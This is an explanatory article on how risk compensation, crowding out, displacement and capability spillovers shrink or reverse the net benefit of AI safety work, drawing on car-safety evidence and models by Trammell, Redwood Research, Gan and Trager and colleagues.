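# Counting offsetting and substitution effects in estimates of what AI safety work achieves

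## Gross and net effects of AI safety work

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy meant to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause. It includes training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, studying models' internal workings, testing models for hazardous abilities before release, and drafting rules for the companies that build them. Many of the people who fund or do this work worry most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and want to know how much a given project lowers the chance of one. The same project can also raise that chance. A filter that stops some misusers may encourage a company to sell a more powerful model, and a method for making a model follow instructions may also make it a better product. Whether a project is worth funding depends on its net effect, which can differ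 a good deal from its effect on the one danger it was designed to reduce.

### What an impact estimate measures

An impact estimate for safety work measures how much a project lowers the probability of some harm, usually alongside the project's cost. A single project can change the probability of a global catastrophe only slightly, so the unit is small. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so a project that lowers that probability from 10% to 9.99% is worth 100 microdooms.

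To get such a figure, an analyst normally starts from a threat model, a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe: who does the damage, with which system, through which steps. One threat model might run as follows. A small group without laboratory training gets a chatbot's help to make a pandemic pathogen, and releases it. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe of this kind at 1% over some period, and expects a new filter on the chatbot's answers to prevent one in a hundred. Then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 100 microdooms. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in the filter example.)

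That 100 is a gross effect, the fall in risk if nobody changes their behaviour and no other risk changes. The analyst assumes that the company sells the same model to the same customers as before, and that attackers give up once the filter stops them. The estimate excludes other threat models, such as an AI system escaping human control or a government using AI to seize permanent power. The gross effect is a sensible starting point because it is the part engineers can test directly. The net effect is the fall in total risk after all the responses and side effects, and it can be negative.

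The gross effect first needs a small correction for other dangers. If independent dangers carry a 20% chance of catastrophe in the same period, then some of the worlds that the filter saves from the pathogen will suffer a catastrophe anyway, which reduces the gross effect from 100 microdooms to 80. From here on, G is the gross effect after this correction.

### Four channels between gross and net

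Some of the effort would have happened anyway. For example, the company's own safety team may have already planned to build a filter next year. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, defines deadweight as the outcomes that would have occurred without an intervention and additionality as those that occur because of it. Its baseline, business as usual, "does not mean doing nothing", because people and organisations continue to pursue their own aims. An analyst who assumes that AI companies would otherwise do nothing will overestimate what outside projects achieve.

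Deadweight is usually partial. In AMION Consulting's *The Additionality of Housing Supply Interventions* (2022), a research report for the British government, additionality includes activity that happens earlier or on a larger scale, so a filter that arrives a year before the company's own version still counts for that year. The official guidance that AMION reproduces puts additionality at 25% or less for schemes that boost housing demand in an upswing, and at 50 to 100% for schemes that add supply in a downturn. Additionality depends more on what others are already doing than on the merits of the scheme. A company has its own commercial reasons to stop a chatbot insulting customers, so outside work on that problem probably adds little. If the company drops its own project because outsiders have finished theirs, economists call this crowding out, and the loss is counted as deadweight.

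Developers and misusers also respond to the filter. A developer that trusts it may release a more capable model, or open the existing one to more people, than it otherwise would. This is risk compensation, riskier use of a system because someone has made it safer. How far the developer goes depends on how readily it trades safety for capability, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. A misuser blocked by the filter may reword the request until it gets through, or switch to a rival's unfiltered model. Switching moves the risk to another model, which is called risk displacement.

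Safety work can increase risk under other threat models even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the extra safety. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping attackers make a pathogen may also turn away vaccine researchers, which would slow down defences against a pathogen that someone made without a chatbot. A government could also use the same detection software to screen its citizens' messages. Either effect may be tiny, but an estimate that only considers attackers using a chatbot to make a pathogen would leave both out.

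The last category is capability externalities, which are advances in what AI systems can do that arise as a by-product of safety work. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce abuse or nonsense, but also more useful and easier to sell, which may bring more powerful systems sooner.

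It can be hard to tell a response to a new protection from an added risk. A workable test is whether the extra risk would still appear if everybody ignored the protection. A misuser would then have no reason to switch models, so the switch counts as a response. A better training method would still spread, so its effects count as added risk. If a developer releases a model earlier partly because of the protection and partly because of the better training method, the analyst has to split the effect between the two categories to avoid counting it twice.

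### The net-effect formula

These channels fit into one line:

net = (1 − c) × [G × (1 − b) − X]

Here G is the gross effect in microdooms, c is the share of the work that others would have done anyway, and b is the share of G that responses cancel. X is the risk, also in microdooms, that the work adds elsewhere by creating new dangers and speeding up capabilities. In an estimate that lists its parts separately, b × G and X are offset terms, meaning lines for risk that the project adds or fails to remove.

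The share c applies to the added risk X as well as to the benefit. With the project, risk falls by G × (1 − b) − X. Without it, other people do a share c of the same work, with its own responses and side effects, so risk falls by c × [G × (1 − b) − X]. The project is responsible only for the difference, (1 − c) × [G × (1 − b) − X], so counting all of X against it would overstate the harm it does. For example, if another laboratory was about to publish the same training method, most of the resulting push to capabilities would have happened without the project.

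British housing appraisers reason in the same way. A new estate may lead builders to put up fewer homes nearby, which appraisers call displacement. AMION Consulting's calculation has one column for the scheme and one for the reference case without it. The appraiser subtracts displacement from each column, then subtracts the reference case from the scheme.

Suppose G = 100 microdooms, c = 0.5, b = 0.3 and X = 20. Responses cancel 30 microdooms and the added risk cancels another 20, which leaves 50. Others would have done half the work anyway, so the net effect is 25 microdooms. Subtracting 50, 30 and 20 from 100 gives zero, which is wrong because half of the 30 and half of the 20 would have happened without the project too.

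If responses are stronger, with b = 1.2, they add back 120 microdooms against a gross gain of 100. The bracket becomes −20 − 20 = −40, and half of that is −20. Even though the filter works as promised, the project has raised the probability of catastrophe by 20 microdooms.

As long as c is below 1, it changes the size of the estimate but not its sign, which depends on whether b + X/G is above or below 1. In the example, X/G is 0.2, so the project breaks even at b = 0.8. The UK government calls this kind of figure a switching value, the level at which a changed assumption stops an option from being value for money, and asks appraisers to calculate it. A switching value is useful here because nobody knows b to one decimal place. If the plausible range for b runs from 0.5 to 1, the estimate has sign uncertainty, meaning the analyst does not know whether the project does good or harm.

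The formula assumes that the work others would have done has the same side effects as the project, which can be false. If others would have built their half of the filter without the 20 microdooms of added risk, all of X is due to the project, and the net effect is 0.5 × 70 − 20 = 15 instead of 25. X can also be negative, when safety work on one danger reduces another. In practice, side effects can be good or bad. AMION Consulting modelled house prices around earlier publicly supported developments and found falls, the sign of possible displacement, in 38% of cases and rises in 44%.

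### The offset ratio

The offset ratio, which is 1 minus the ratio of net to gross effect, makes it easier to compare projects of different sizes. A project with a gross effect of 100 and a net effect of 25 has an offset ratio of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of its gross effect is offset.

| Offset ratio | Name | Example with G = 100 | Net effect (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No offset | c = 0, b = 0, X = 0 | 100 |
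| 0.75 | Partial offset | c = 0.5, b = 0.3, X = 20 | 25 |
| 1 | Full offset | c = 0.5, b = 0.8, X = 20 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Backfire (more than full offset) | c = 0.5, b = 1.2, X = 20 | −20 |

The word "backfire" comes from energy economics, where the same problem arises. A better-insulated house is cheaper to heat, so people heat it more, and the saving falls short of the engineers' forecast. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC 2007) uses "backfire" when this rebound is large enough to raise total energy consumption. The ratio b can also be negative. If rival companies copy the filter once they see it working, their response adds to the gain, and the net effect can exceed the gross one.

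Projects with the same ratio can carry different risks of harm. A project with c = 0.9 and no other offsets has a ratio of 0.9, and so does a project with c = 0, b = 0.7 and X = 20. Both deliver 10 microdooms. But the duplicated project is at worst a waste of money, while the other does net harm if b is actually 0.85. An estimate should therefore show c, b and X separately alongside the ratio.

### Peltzman and the car-safety evidence

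The standard reference for risk compensation is a 1975 study of car safety by the economist Sam Peltzman. Engineering studies implied that US highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the seat belts and other devices that regulators had required. Peltzman estimated that drivers had offset almost all of this gain, so that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident result, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", which is an offset ratio of about 1.

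Later researchers mostly find a much smaller offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in similar time-series data, but thought that the direct engineering effects of the devices "swamp" it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared US states and found that belt use lowers deaths, though by clearly less than the official estimate, and found no significant support for compensating behaviour. These two findings are compatible, since an observed effect can fall short of an engineering forecast because the forecast was too high, not only because people drove faster. An error in G, the denominator of the offset ratio, therefore makes the ratio inaccurate too.

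*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the comparison of states with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. If belted drivers took more risks, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. They did not rise in the main estimates, although some versions that weight states by population do show a rise. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with his university's business school, Peltzman calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics accept the theory but dispute the size of the response in particular cases.

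The size of the offset is hard to estimate, for a reason that also applies to AI. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most research on car safety cannot identify causal effects, because drivers adjust to the protection they have. Police crash reports leave out every trip that ended safely, and drivers in a controlled test have nothing real to gain or lose, so neither source shows how drivers compensate. Maheshri and Winston prefer studies that use aggregate data, the kind of data used by Cohen and Einav and by Anderson and colleagues, though such studies can answer only a limited set of questions. A laboratory test of an AI safeguard on a fixed list of dangerous requests is much like the controlled driving test. The developer cannot respond by releasing a model sooner, and the attacker cannot switch to another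 model, so the result is at best an estimate of G.

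## Theory: how one developer responds when AI becomes safer

Laboratory tests cannot measure b, the share of the gross effect that responses cancel. One way to estimate it is to model a developer's goals and work out how it would respond if its system became safer. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) does this for the simplest case, a single AI company with no competitors.

### Trammell's model

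In Trammell's model, an AI company, or lab, deploys a system that either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. S is the amount of safety work done on the system. The lab chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is and how widely the lab deploys it. The constant k is the value that people at the lab place on life without the AI, on a scale where the catastrophe scores zero. If k is positive, they would rather never deploy than be wiped out.

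If the system is safe, the lab's utility is C + k. Trammell can write it this simply because he defines one unit of C as whatever increase in capability gives the lab one more unit of utility. The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. Survival is certain when C is zero. It falls as C grows, and it falls more slowly when people have done more safety work. The lab picks the C that maximises its expected utility:

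exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Raising C by a small unit increases the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and cuts the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The lab keeps going while the gain is the larger of the two, and stops when they are equal, at C + k = S. So it chooses C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is below k. Putting that choice into the survival formula gives

survival = exp(−(1 − k/S))

For any positive k, more safety work lowers the probability of survival, because k/S shrinks as S grows. The probability falls from 1, where the lab deploys nothing, towards exp(−1), about 0.37. If k is zero, it is about 0.37 however much safety work people do. Safety work raises it only if k is negative, meaning that the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

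This depends on who moves first. In Trammell's model, the safety researchers do their work and the lab then chooses C. If the lab fixed C first and outsiders added safety work afterwards, the lab could not respond and the work would have its full gross effect. Trammell thinks people often assume this second order without noticing, and he finds it in the standard formula that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, uses to compare causes. In practice the two orders mix, because a company eventually revises its plans in response to a paper, but not on the day it comes out. Trammell also assumes that the lab does no safety work of its own, which rules out crowding out and leaves risk compensation as the only response.

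### The model in numbers

If k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is exp(−1/2), or 0.61. Suppose researchers double the safety work, so S = 4. If the lab left C at 1, survival would rise to exp(−1/4), or 0.78, a gross gain of 0.17. But the lab now prefers C = 3, so survival falls to exp(−3/4), or 0.47. The net loss is 0.13, so the offset ratio is 1 + 0.13/0.17, or about 1.8.

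The lab is acting rationally by its own values. Its expected utility was 0.61 × 2 = 1.2 before the extra safety work. At S = 4, it gets 0.78 × 2 = 1.6 if it leaves C alone and 0.47 × 4 = 1.9 if it raises C to 3. It accepts a lower chance of survival because the payoff is larger. Someone who shared the lab's values would be pleased with the safety work, while someone who only counts microdooms would call it a disaster. Trammell's practical advice is for readers who want only to maximise the probability of survival.

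The result depends heavily on k:

| k | C at S = 2 | Survival at S = 2 | Survival at S = 4 if C stays put | C the lab picks at S = 4 | Survival at S = 4 after the response | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 4 | 0.37 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

A lab with a low k offsets less of the benefit of safety work, but it is also far more reckless to begin with, so a small offset does not show that a developer is careful.

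The offset ratio b stops working when S starts below k. The lab then deploys nothing and survival is certain, so more safety work has a gross effect, G, of zero. If that work raises S just far enough above k for the lab to deploy, it creates a risk that wasn't there before, but b × G is still zero. An analyst has to enter that harm as a separate offset term.

### Carrots, potatoes and the price of capabilities

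Trammell explains the result with a shopper who spends a fixed budget on carrots and potatoes. Suppose she has 20 coins, each vegetable costs one coin, and she buys ten of each. Better farming then lets growers produce 1.2 carrots with the land and labour that used to produce one, and the price of a carrot falls to 0.83 coins. (The 1.2 is Trammell's figure and the rest are invented.) She will probably buy more carrots, but how many potatoes she buys depends on her tastes. If the two are much the same to her, she might buy 15 carrots and have money left for only 7.5 potatoes. If she likes a stew with a set mix of both, she might buy 11 carrots and 10.8 potatoes. She might also buy 12 carrots and still buy ten potatoes.

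The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of carrots to potatoes she buys, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. When she buys 12 carrots and 10 potatoes, the ratio has risen by the same factor as the relative price has fallen, so the elasticity is 1. Economists call such tastes Cobb-Douglas. Cheaper carrots lead her to buy fewer potatoes if the elasticity is above 1 and more if it is below 1.

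The lab trades capabilities against survival as a shopper trades carrots against potatoes. At S = 2, it can have C = 1 with a survival probability of 0.61. At S = 4, it can have C = 2 with the same survival probability, and the same doubling applies at every other level of survival. Safety work therefore lets the lab give up less survival for each increase in capabilities. This is like better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper and which a government should fund if it wants people to eat more carrots.

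When k = 0, the lab's utility is survival times capabilities C, which is Cobb-Douglas. If AI becomes safer, the lab uses the whole gain to build more capabilities, and survival stays where it was. When k is positive, the lab gets some utility from surviving even without the AI, which makes survival and capabilities easier to substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution is then 1 + k/(2C), which is always above 1, so the lab responds to safer AI by accepting a lower chance of survival.

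The price-cut reading works for any survival curve that safety work stretches, so that the lab can have some multiple of its old capabilities at the old level of risk. One reader of the post objected that the original curve leaves out useful AI that poses no threat at all. Trammell answered with another curve, 1 − C²/S, which is flat near C = 0. A lab with k = 0 then chooses C = √(S/3), and survival is 2/3 whatever S is, so the offset is again full. Another of his examples, S/(C + S), gives no best choice to compare when S is above k, because the lab's expected utility keeps rising with C.

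### A ceiling on useful capabilities

In the model so far, the lab can always gain by raising C. Trammell regards this as unrealistic because more capable systems cost more to build and run, so at some point a company would stop raising C even if safety were no concern. Suppose that point is C = 3, with k = 1 as before.

| S | C without a cap | Survival without a cap | C capped at 3 | Survival with the cap |
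|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the cap, survival falls until S = 4 and then rises. Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical, and gives the example of aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be very few crashes. Early safety improvements led more people to fly, and later ones greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight.

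The U-shape makes it hard to value a single project. Raising S from 2 to 4 does harm, while raising it from 4 to 8 does good, with no offset at all. Funding the first step may still be right if others will go on to raise S to 30, but an estimate of that step alone cannot show this.

The sudden change at the cap comes from the model's simplicity. Trammell writes that making planes 1% safer would surely make pilots slightly more careless, though not 1% more. Near the point where extra capability stops being worth much, a lab still holds back a little for safety, so it has a little room to respond.

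### Are developers holding back?

Trammell identifies two conditions under which safety work should typically do more harm than good. The lab must prefer not deploying to the catastrophe (k is positive), and it must currently get far less from deployment than it would if safety were no concern (C is far below its cap).

His comparisons between activities depend mostly on the condition about the cap. He argues that heroin kills fewer people than alcohol only because its dangers put most people off. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, he thinks more people would eventually use it than now drink, and more would die of it. He finds the evidence for compensation especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster often makes a driver noticeably more likely to win. An airline passenger would gain little from a reckless pilot beyond a cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved.

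In the comments on the post, one reader questioned whether AI companies meet this condition. Compensation requires what the reader called "meaningful restraint", which means companies must be achieving much less than they could if they weren't worried about safety. The reader didn't think they were, and thought they might never be. If companies move as fast as they can whatever the danger, they have no restraint to relax, and safety work is simply good.

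Trammell largely accepted this. He said he didn't know whether the effect was big for AI, and guessed that safety concerns were not holding companies back much in 2024. But he thought this had a good chance of changing once systems offered enormous benefits along with enormous risks, because a company would then gain a great deal from each improvement in safety. How much safety concerns hold companies back looks like the right question to focus on, and his guess about the future has been fairly accurate, since some developers were delaying models on safety grounds by 2026.

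The same reader also argued that safety work could reduce risk even if developers do hold back. When developers are generally restrained, much of the danger comes from whichever one underestimates the risk and presses ahead. Much technical safety work helps people form a shared understanding of how dangerous systems are, so it could reduce risk in the situation where compensation is strongest. Trammell replied that this would be a reason to make sure safety work keeps serving that purpose.

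A toy model by Carlsmith, described in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also centers on restraint. A developer is safe as long as its "capability frontier", the most advanced AI it has developed or deployed, stays below its "safety range", the level it can handle safely. If a developer always stops at the edge of its safety range, it will use any extension of the range to advance its capabilities, but it will stay safe. All the gains from safety work then go into capabilities, without causing harm. The harm in Trammell's model arises because the lab trades off risk and has no limit that it refuses to cross.

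*Against racing to AGI* also describes a drawback of speed that Trammell's model leaves out. If a developer moves twice as fast, AI systems at each level of capability have half as long to help with safety research before newer ones replace them. So a developer that responds to better safety by speeding up may also get less safety work done at every later stage.

### Misjudged risks and delayed responses

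Many people in AI safety think the big companies underestimate the risks they are running. Trammell shows that underestimating risk can make compensation stronger or weaker, or leave it much the same. Suppose the lab always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.17 at S = 4. The lab's mistake makes the world much more dangerous, but safety work still lowers survival when k is positive and raises it when k is negative.

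An error about how much each extra piece of safety work achieves matters more. Suppose the lab acts as if safety depended on S squared. It then chooses C = 3 at S = 2 and C = 15 at S = 4, and survival falls from 0.22 to 0.02. If it believes that safety depends only on the square root of S, it is cautious, and survival falls from 0.81 to 0.78 over the same range, then rises to 0.83 at S = 16. Safety work is therefore most dangerous when people overrate it and best when they underrate it.

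Another commenter doubted that safety researchers and company leaders want different things, and thought they mostly disagree about the facts. Trammell answered that a disagreement about the overall size of the risk changes who works on what but has little effect on risk compensation. A disagreement about how much additional safety work helps can change the result.

After a safety improvement, the system is safer at least until the developer raises capabilities in response. This delay is one of Trammell's reasons for thinking that compensation is usually partial in practice, even though his basic model gives more than full offset. His other reason is that his two conditions often fail, especially the one about holding back. The delay also makes compensation hard to detect. A researcher who sees no change in a company's plans a month after publishing a paper has learned very little about what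 the paper will lead to.

Drivers also respond slowly, because they need time to notice that cars have become safer, perhaps by seeing fewer friends injured, and speed limits take time to change. Trammell uses this delay to question the studies that find little compensation on the roads, and he adds an old thought experiment. If car makers fitted steering wheels with metal spikes pointing at the driver's chest, everyone would drive more carefully, so the response cannot be zero. He is right, but the example only shows that people respond to a huge change in danger. It leaves open how much they respond to the modest changes that seat belts and most AI safeguards make.

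### Which safety work loses least

Trammell uses the model to advise people choosing what to work on. Other things being equal, they should prefer areas where developers will take a long time to respond. They should also look for work that helps most at modest levels of capability. Ideally, the work would improve the safety of a medium-capability system that the company was going to release anyway, but not of a more powerful system that it was holding back out of fear.

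He cautions that a company is more likely to do its own safety work on the systems it is about to release, so outside work on more powerful systems is less likely to duplicate the company's. An estimate for a project on near-term systems might therefore combine a low b with a high c, the share of the work that others would have done anyway.

The offset also depends on k. When safety work reduces the risk that comes with each gain in capabilities, a developer with a low k offsets less of it. Trammell suggests that k might be higher in the United States than in China because Americans are richer. If so, this kind of work would be offset more on American-style systems. When safety work instead reduces how much capability a developer must give up to become safer, it achieves more at a developer with a high k, because that developer shifts towards survival more readily.

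A rule could avoid this problem by requiring more safety and limiting capabilities at the same time, so that the developer can't use the safety gain to increase capabilities. Testing a model and publishing the results may persuade a developer that the risk is higher than it thought, in which case its response would reduce risk. Trammell notes that such measures could still backfire for other reasons.

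### The dangerous valley

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, described a similar problem before Trammell's post, without equations. They attribute it to externalities, meaning the harms that a developer's decision to release a system can impose on others. If the system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer withholds it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very safe, the developer releases it and society is mostly fine. In between is a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for the developer to want to release it but too risky for everyone else.

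An invented example shows how wide the valley can be. A developer gains 10 from releasing a system and loses 50 if there is a catastrophe, so it releases whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. Society gains 30 and loses 3,000, so it wants a release only when the chance is below 1%. Alignment work that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back, which exposes the world to a 10% chance of catastrophe. Further work that cuts the chance from 10% to 2% brings a benefit with no offset, because the developer had already released the system. Here the offset comes all at once, when the chance falls below 20%, whereas the lab in Trammell's model adjusts gradually.

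Guest and colleagues assume that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately, and they treat mistaken confidence as a separate problem. They point out that the valley also exists for regulators and for the decision to start training a model, since a model may be dangerous before anyone releases it. Their remedies aim at the gap between the two thresholds. A licensing authority could refuse a release that the developer wants, and better security would keep a reckless group from stealing a model and releasing it. They are confident that such measures can make alignment work very beneficial overall, but this is hard to check because they don't estimate how often systems are in the valley.

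### Developers with a limited safety budget

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can improve safety technology, so that the same loss of usefulness gives more protection, or enlarge the safety budget, the amount of usefulness the developer is willing to lose.

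Suppose a developer will give up at most 10% of a product's usefulness for safety. A monitoring system reduces usefulness by 6% and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. A second safeguard reduces usefulness by 8% and cuts the chance by 3 points. Using both would exceed the limit, so the developer installs only the monitoring. If researchers halve the loss of usefulness from each safeguard, the two together reduce it by 7%, the developer installs both, and the risk falls by 7 points instead of 4. The 10% limit hasn't changed, so the developer takes all of the gain as safety.

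Now suppose the developer decides on a level of risk that it will tolerate, and monitoring alone is enough to reach it. The developer gives up 3% of its product's usefulness for monitoring instead of 6%, so the product is more useful but the risk is unchanged. An estimate that credited the researchers with 3 extra points would be 3 points too high. The technology is the same in both cases. The developer keeps the safety gain if it has fixed how much usefulness it will give up, and trades the gain for usefulness if it has fixed how much risk it will accept.

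Regulation can set a limit on either risk or development time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, while nobody knows how productive the safety research is. If regulators cap the monthly chance of catastrophe, the lab slows down as much as it must to stay under the cap. In a scenario built on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan sets the cap so that it delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected. The delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. More productive safety research therefore mostly shortens the delay, though it also reduces total risk somewhat because the lab spends fewer months at the cap.

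Alternatively, the lab can fix the share of computing power that goes to each use. It then reaches each capability milestone on the same date however productive safety research is, and any improvement goes into lower risk. With capability research held to 7.7% of computing power instead of 50%, the lab in Gan's model takes 30 months rather than 18 to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models. Across the ten versions Gan tries of how safety research might work, the rule lowers the chance by 15 to 71 percentage points. All of these figures rest on the forecasters' judgments, so the contrast between the rules is more trustworthy than their exact sizes.

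Redwood Research thinks the budget picture fits some real situations well, such as a company that gives in, up to some fixed cost, to safety-minded staff who can threaten to quit. The staff choose the measures, so they pick those that reduce risk most for the money. The picture fits badly when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because the company then does whatever satisfies them. A cheap and effective safeguard may go unused because nobody outside can check it, in which case the estimate of the gross effect was too high from the start. Redwood Research expects both kinds of situation and suspects that the second, messier kind may matter more.

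A rule that limited each company's yearly risk of an AI takeover would make developers trade efficiently, but Redwood Research doubts that regulators will adopt one. It expects companies to run a risk of around 10 or 20% a year, which would look insane to a regulator, who would demand something much more drastic than a limit.

### Risk from acting and risk from not acting

Redwood Research also considers a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, for example because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. For this developer, safety can mean the probability that its own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness the probability that nobody else causes one. The developer runs an action risk by deploying its system and an inaction risk by going too slowly. Because both are probabilities of the same kind of disaster, they can be added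 together, and the developer should minimise their sum.

Counting inaction risk as well as action risk changes the estimated offset. Suppose each is 10%, for a total of 20% if we ignore their small overlap. A new safeguard would cut action risk to 6% if the developer changed nothing else. Instead the developer moves faster, so action risk falls only to 8%, but inaction risk falls to 7%. An analyst who counts only the risk from the developer's own AI finds a gross effect of 4 percentage points, a net effect of 2, and an offset ratio of 0.5. But combined risk falls from 20% to 15%, so the net effect is 5 points, larger than the gross effect of 4, and the offset ratio is −0.25.

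If a developer minimises the sum and judges both risks correctly, its response can't turn a safety improvement into a loss. It can always change nothing and keep the full 4 points, so it will speed up only if that does better. Redwood Research concludes that capability advances can even lead such a developer to spend more on safety, because a developer with a bigger lead gains less from a little more speed. It adds that this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances leak to competitors through products, new hires and hacking.

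The result then depends on whether the developer is right about the inaction risk. In the example, speeding up adds 2 points back to the action risk, so it avoids raising total risk only if it takes at least 2 points off the danger from others. If the true reduction is 1 point, total risk ends at 17%, and speeding up has cancelled a quarter of the safeguard's gross effect. If the competitor was never dangerous, speeding up has cancelled half. A company has a motive to believe that its competitors are dangerous. Those competitors may also speed up in reply, which a model with a single developer leaves out.

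## Theory: how competing developers respond

A developer with competitors has another reason to turn extra safety into extra capability, because a rival that does so may take the market. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds software for studying AI competition, then turned their safety-performance tradeoff model into a web app that lets users set the assumptions and compare two scenarios.

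### Equilibrium between two labs

In models like this, each developer's payoff depends on what the others do, so the analyst looks for an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own, though they may all dislike the result.

Mckay Jensen's explainer *Safety and performance with competing managers* has an example with two fictional labs, ShallowMind and ClosedAI. Each can take a risky action that triples its own payoff but brings a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. The table lists ShallowMind's expected payoff first, then ClosedAI's.

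| | ClosedAI plays safe | ClosedAI takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowMind plays safe | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| ShallowMind takes the risk | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

ClosedAI and ShallowMind each get more by taking the risk, whatever the other does. So both take it, the chance of disaster is 75%, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75 when it could have had 1. Each lab counts its own loss from a disaster but not its rival's.

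Now suppose that the risky action originally had a 70% chance of disaster. A lab that took it alone would have an expected payoff of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is less than 1, so both labs would play safe. A safety breakthrough that cuts the 70% to 50% makes both labs take the risk, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster goes from zero to 75%. A much better breakthrough, which cuts the 70% to 10%, still leaves that chance at 19%. This is a two-developer version of the dangerous valley described by Guest and colleagues.

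### The safety-performance tradeoff

In the model of Trager and his co-authors, each developer chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. Higher performance makes the developer more likely to win the competition, while higher safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so that a system of any given performance is safer than before. The developer can keep its old performance and gain the extra safety, or move along the new curve to a riskier and more capable system.

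Modeling Cooperation introduces the model with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as ever. In the model, this happens because companies take on more risk to outcompete one another, which can cancel the whole benefit.

A simplified version with invented formulas shows the arithmetic. Two labs choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and the probability that neither lab causes a disaster is exp(−(p₁² + p₂²)/S), where S is the amount of safety work. A lab's payoff is 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, and 0 otherwise. Neither lab can go above p = 1, the performance boundary, which works like the cap in Trammell's model.

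The result depends on how performance decides the winner. In a ratio contest, a lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, p₁/(p₁ + p₂). When the labs are level, a small increase in p raises this chance by a proportion 1/(2p) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 2p/S. These effects balance at p = √S/2, where the probability of survival is exp(−1/2), or 0.61, for any S. In a lead contest, the chance of winning depends only on the gap in performance, and each unit of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.7. When the labs are level, the proportional gain from a small increase in p is then 1/2 whatever the value of p, so the labs choose p = S/4, and the probability of survival is exp(−S/8), which falls as S grows.

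| S | Performance, ratio contest | Survival, ratio contest | Performance, lead contest | Survival, lead contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |

In the ratio contest, quadrupling S from 1 to 4 does not improve survival. After that the labs are at the boundary, and further safety work has its full gross effect. In the lead contest, the same increase cuts survival from 0.88 to 0.61, and survival does not return to 0.88 until S reaches 16. This is why Modeling Cooperation concludes that only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help when companies are somewhat careful and operate far from the boundary. Safety research is then most useful when companies don't care about safety, because they are probably at the boundary already, where any improvement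 helps.

A lone developer in Trammell's model behaves similarly, but it gains something from the risk it takes. Here each lab has a 50% chance of winning in every row of the table. If the two labs could agree to hold performance near zero, each would keep that 50% chance and would almost certainly survive.

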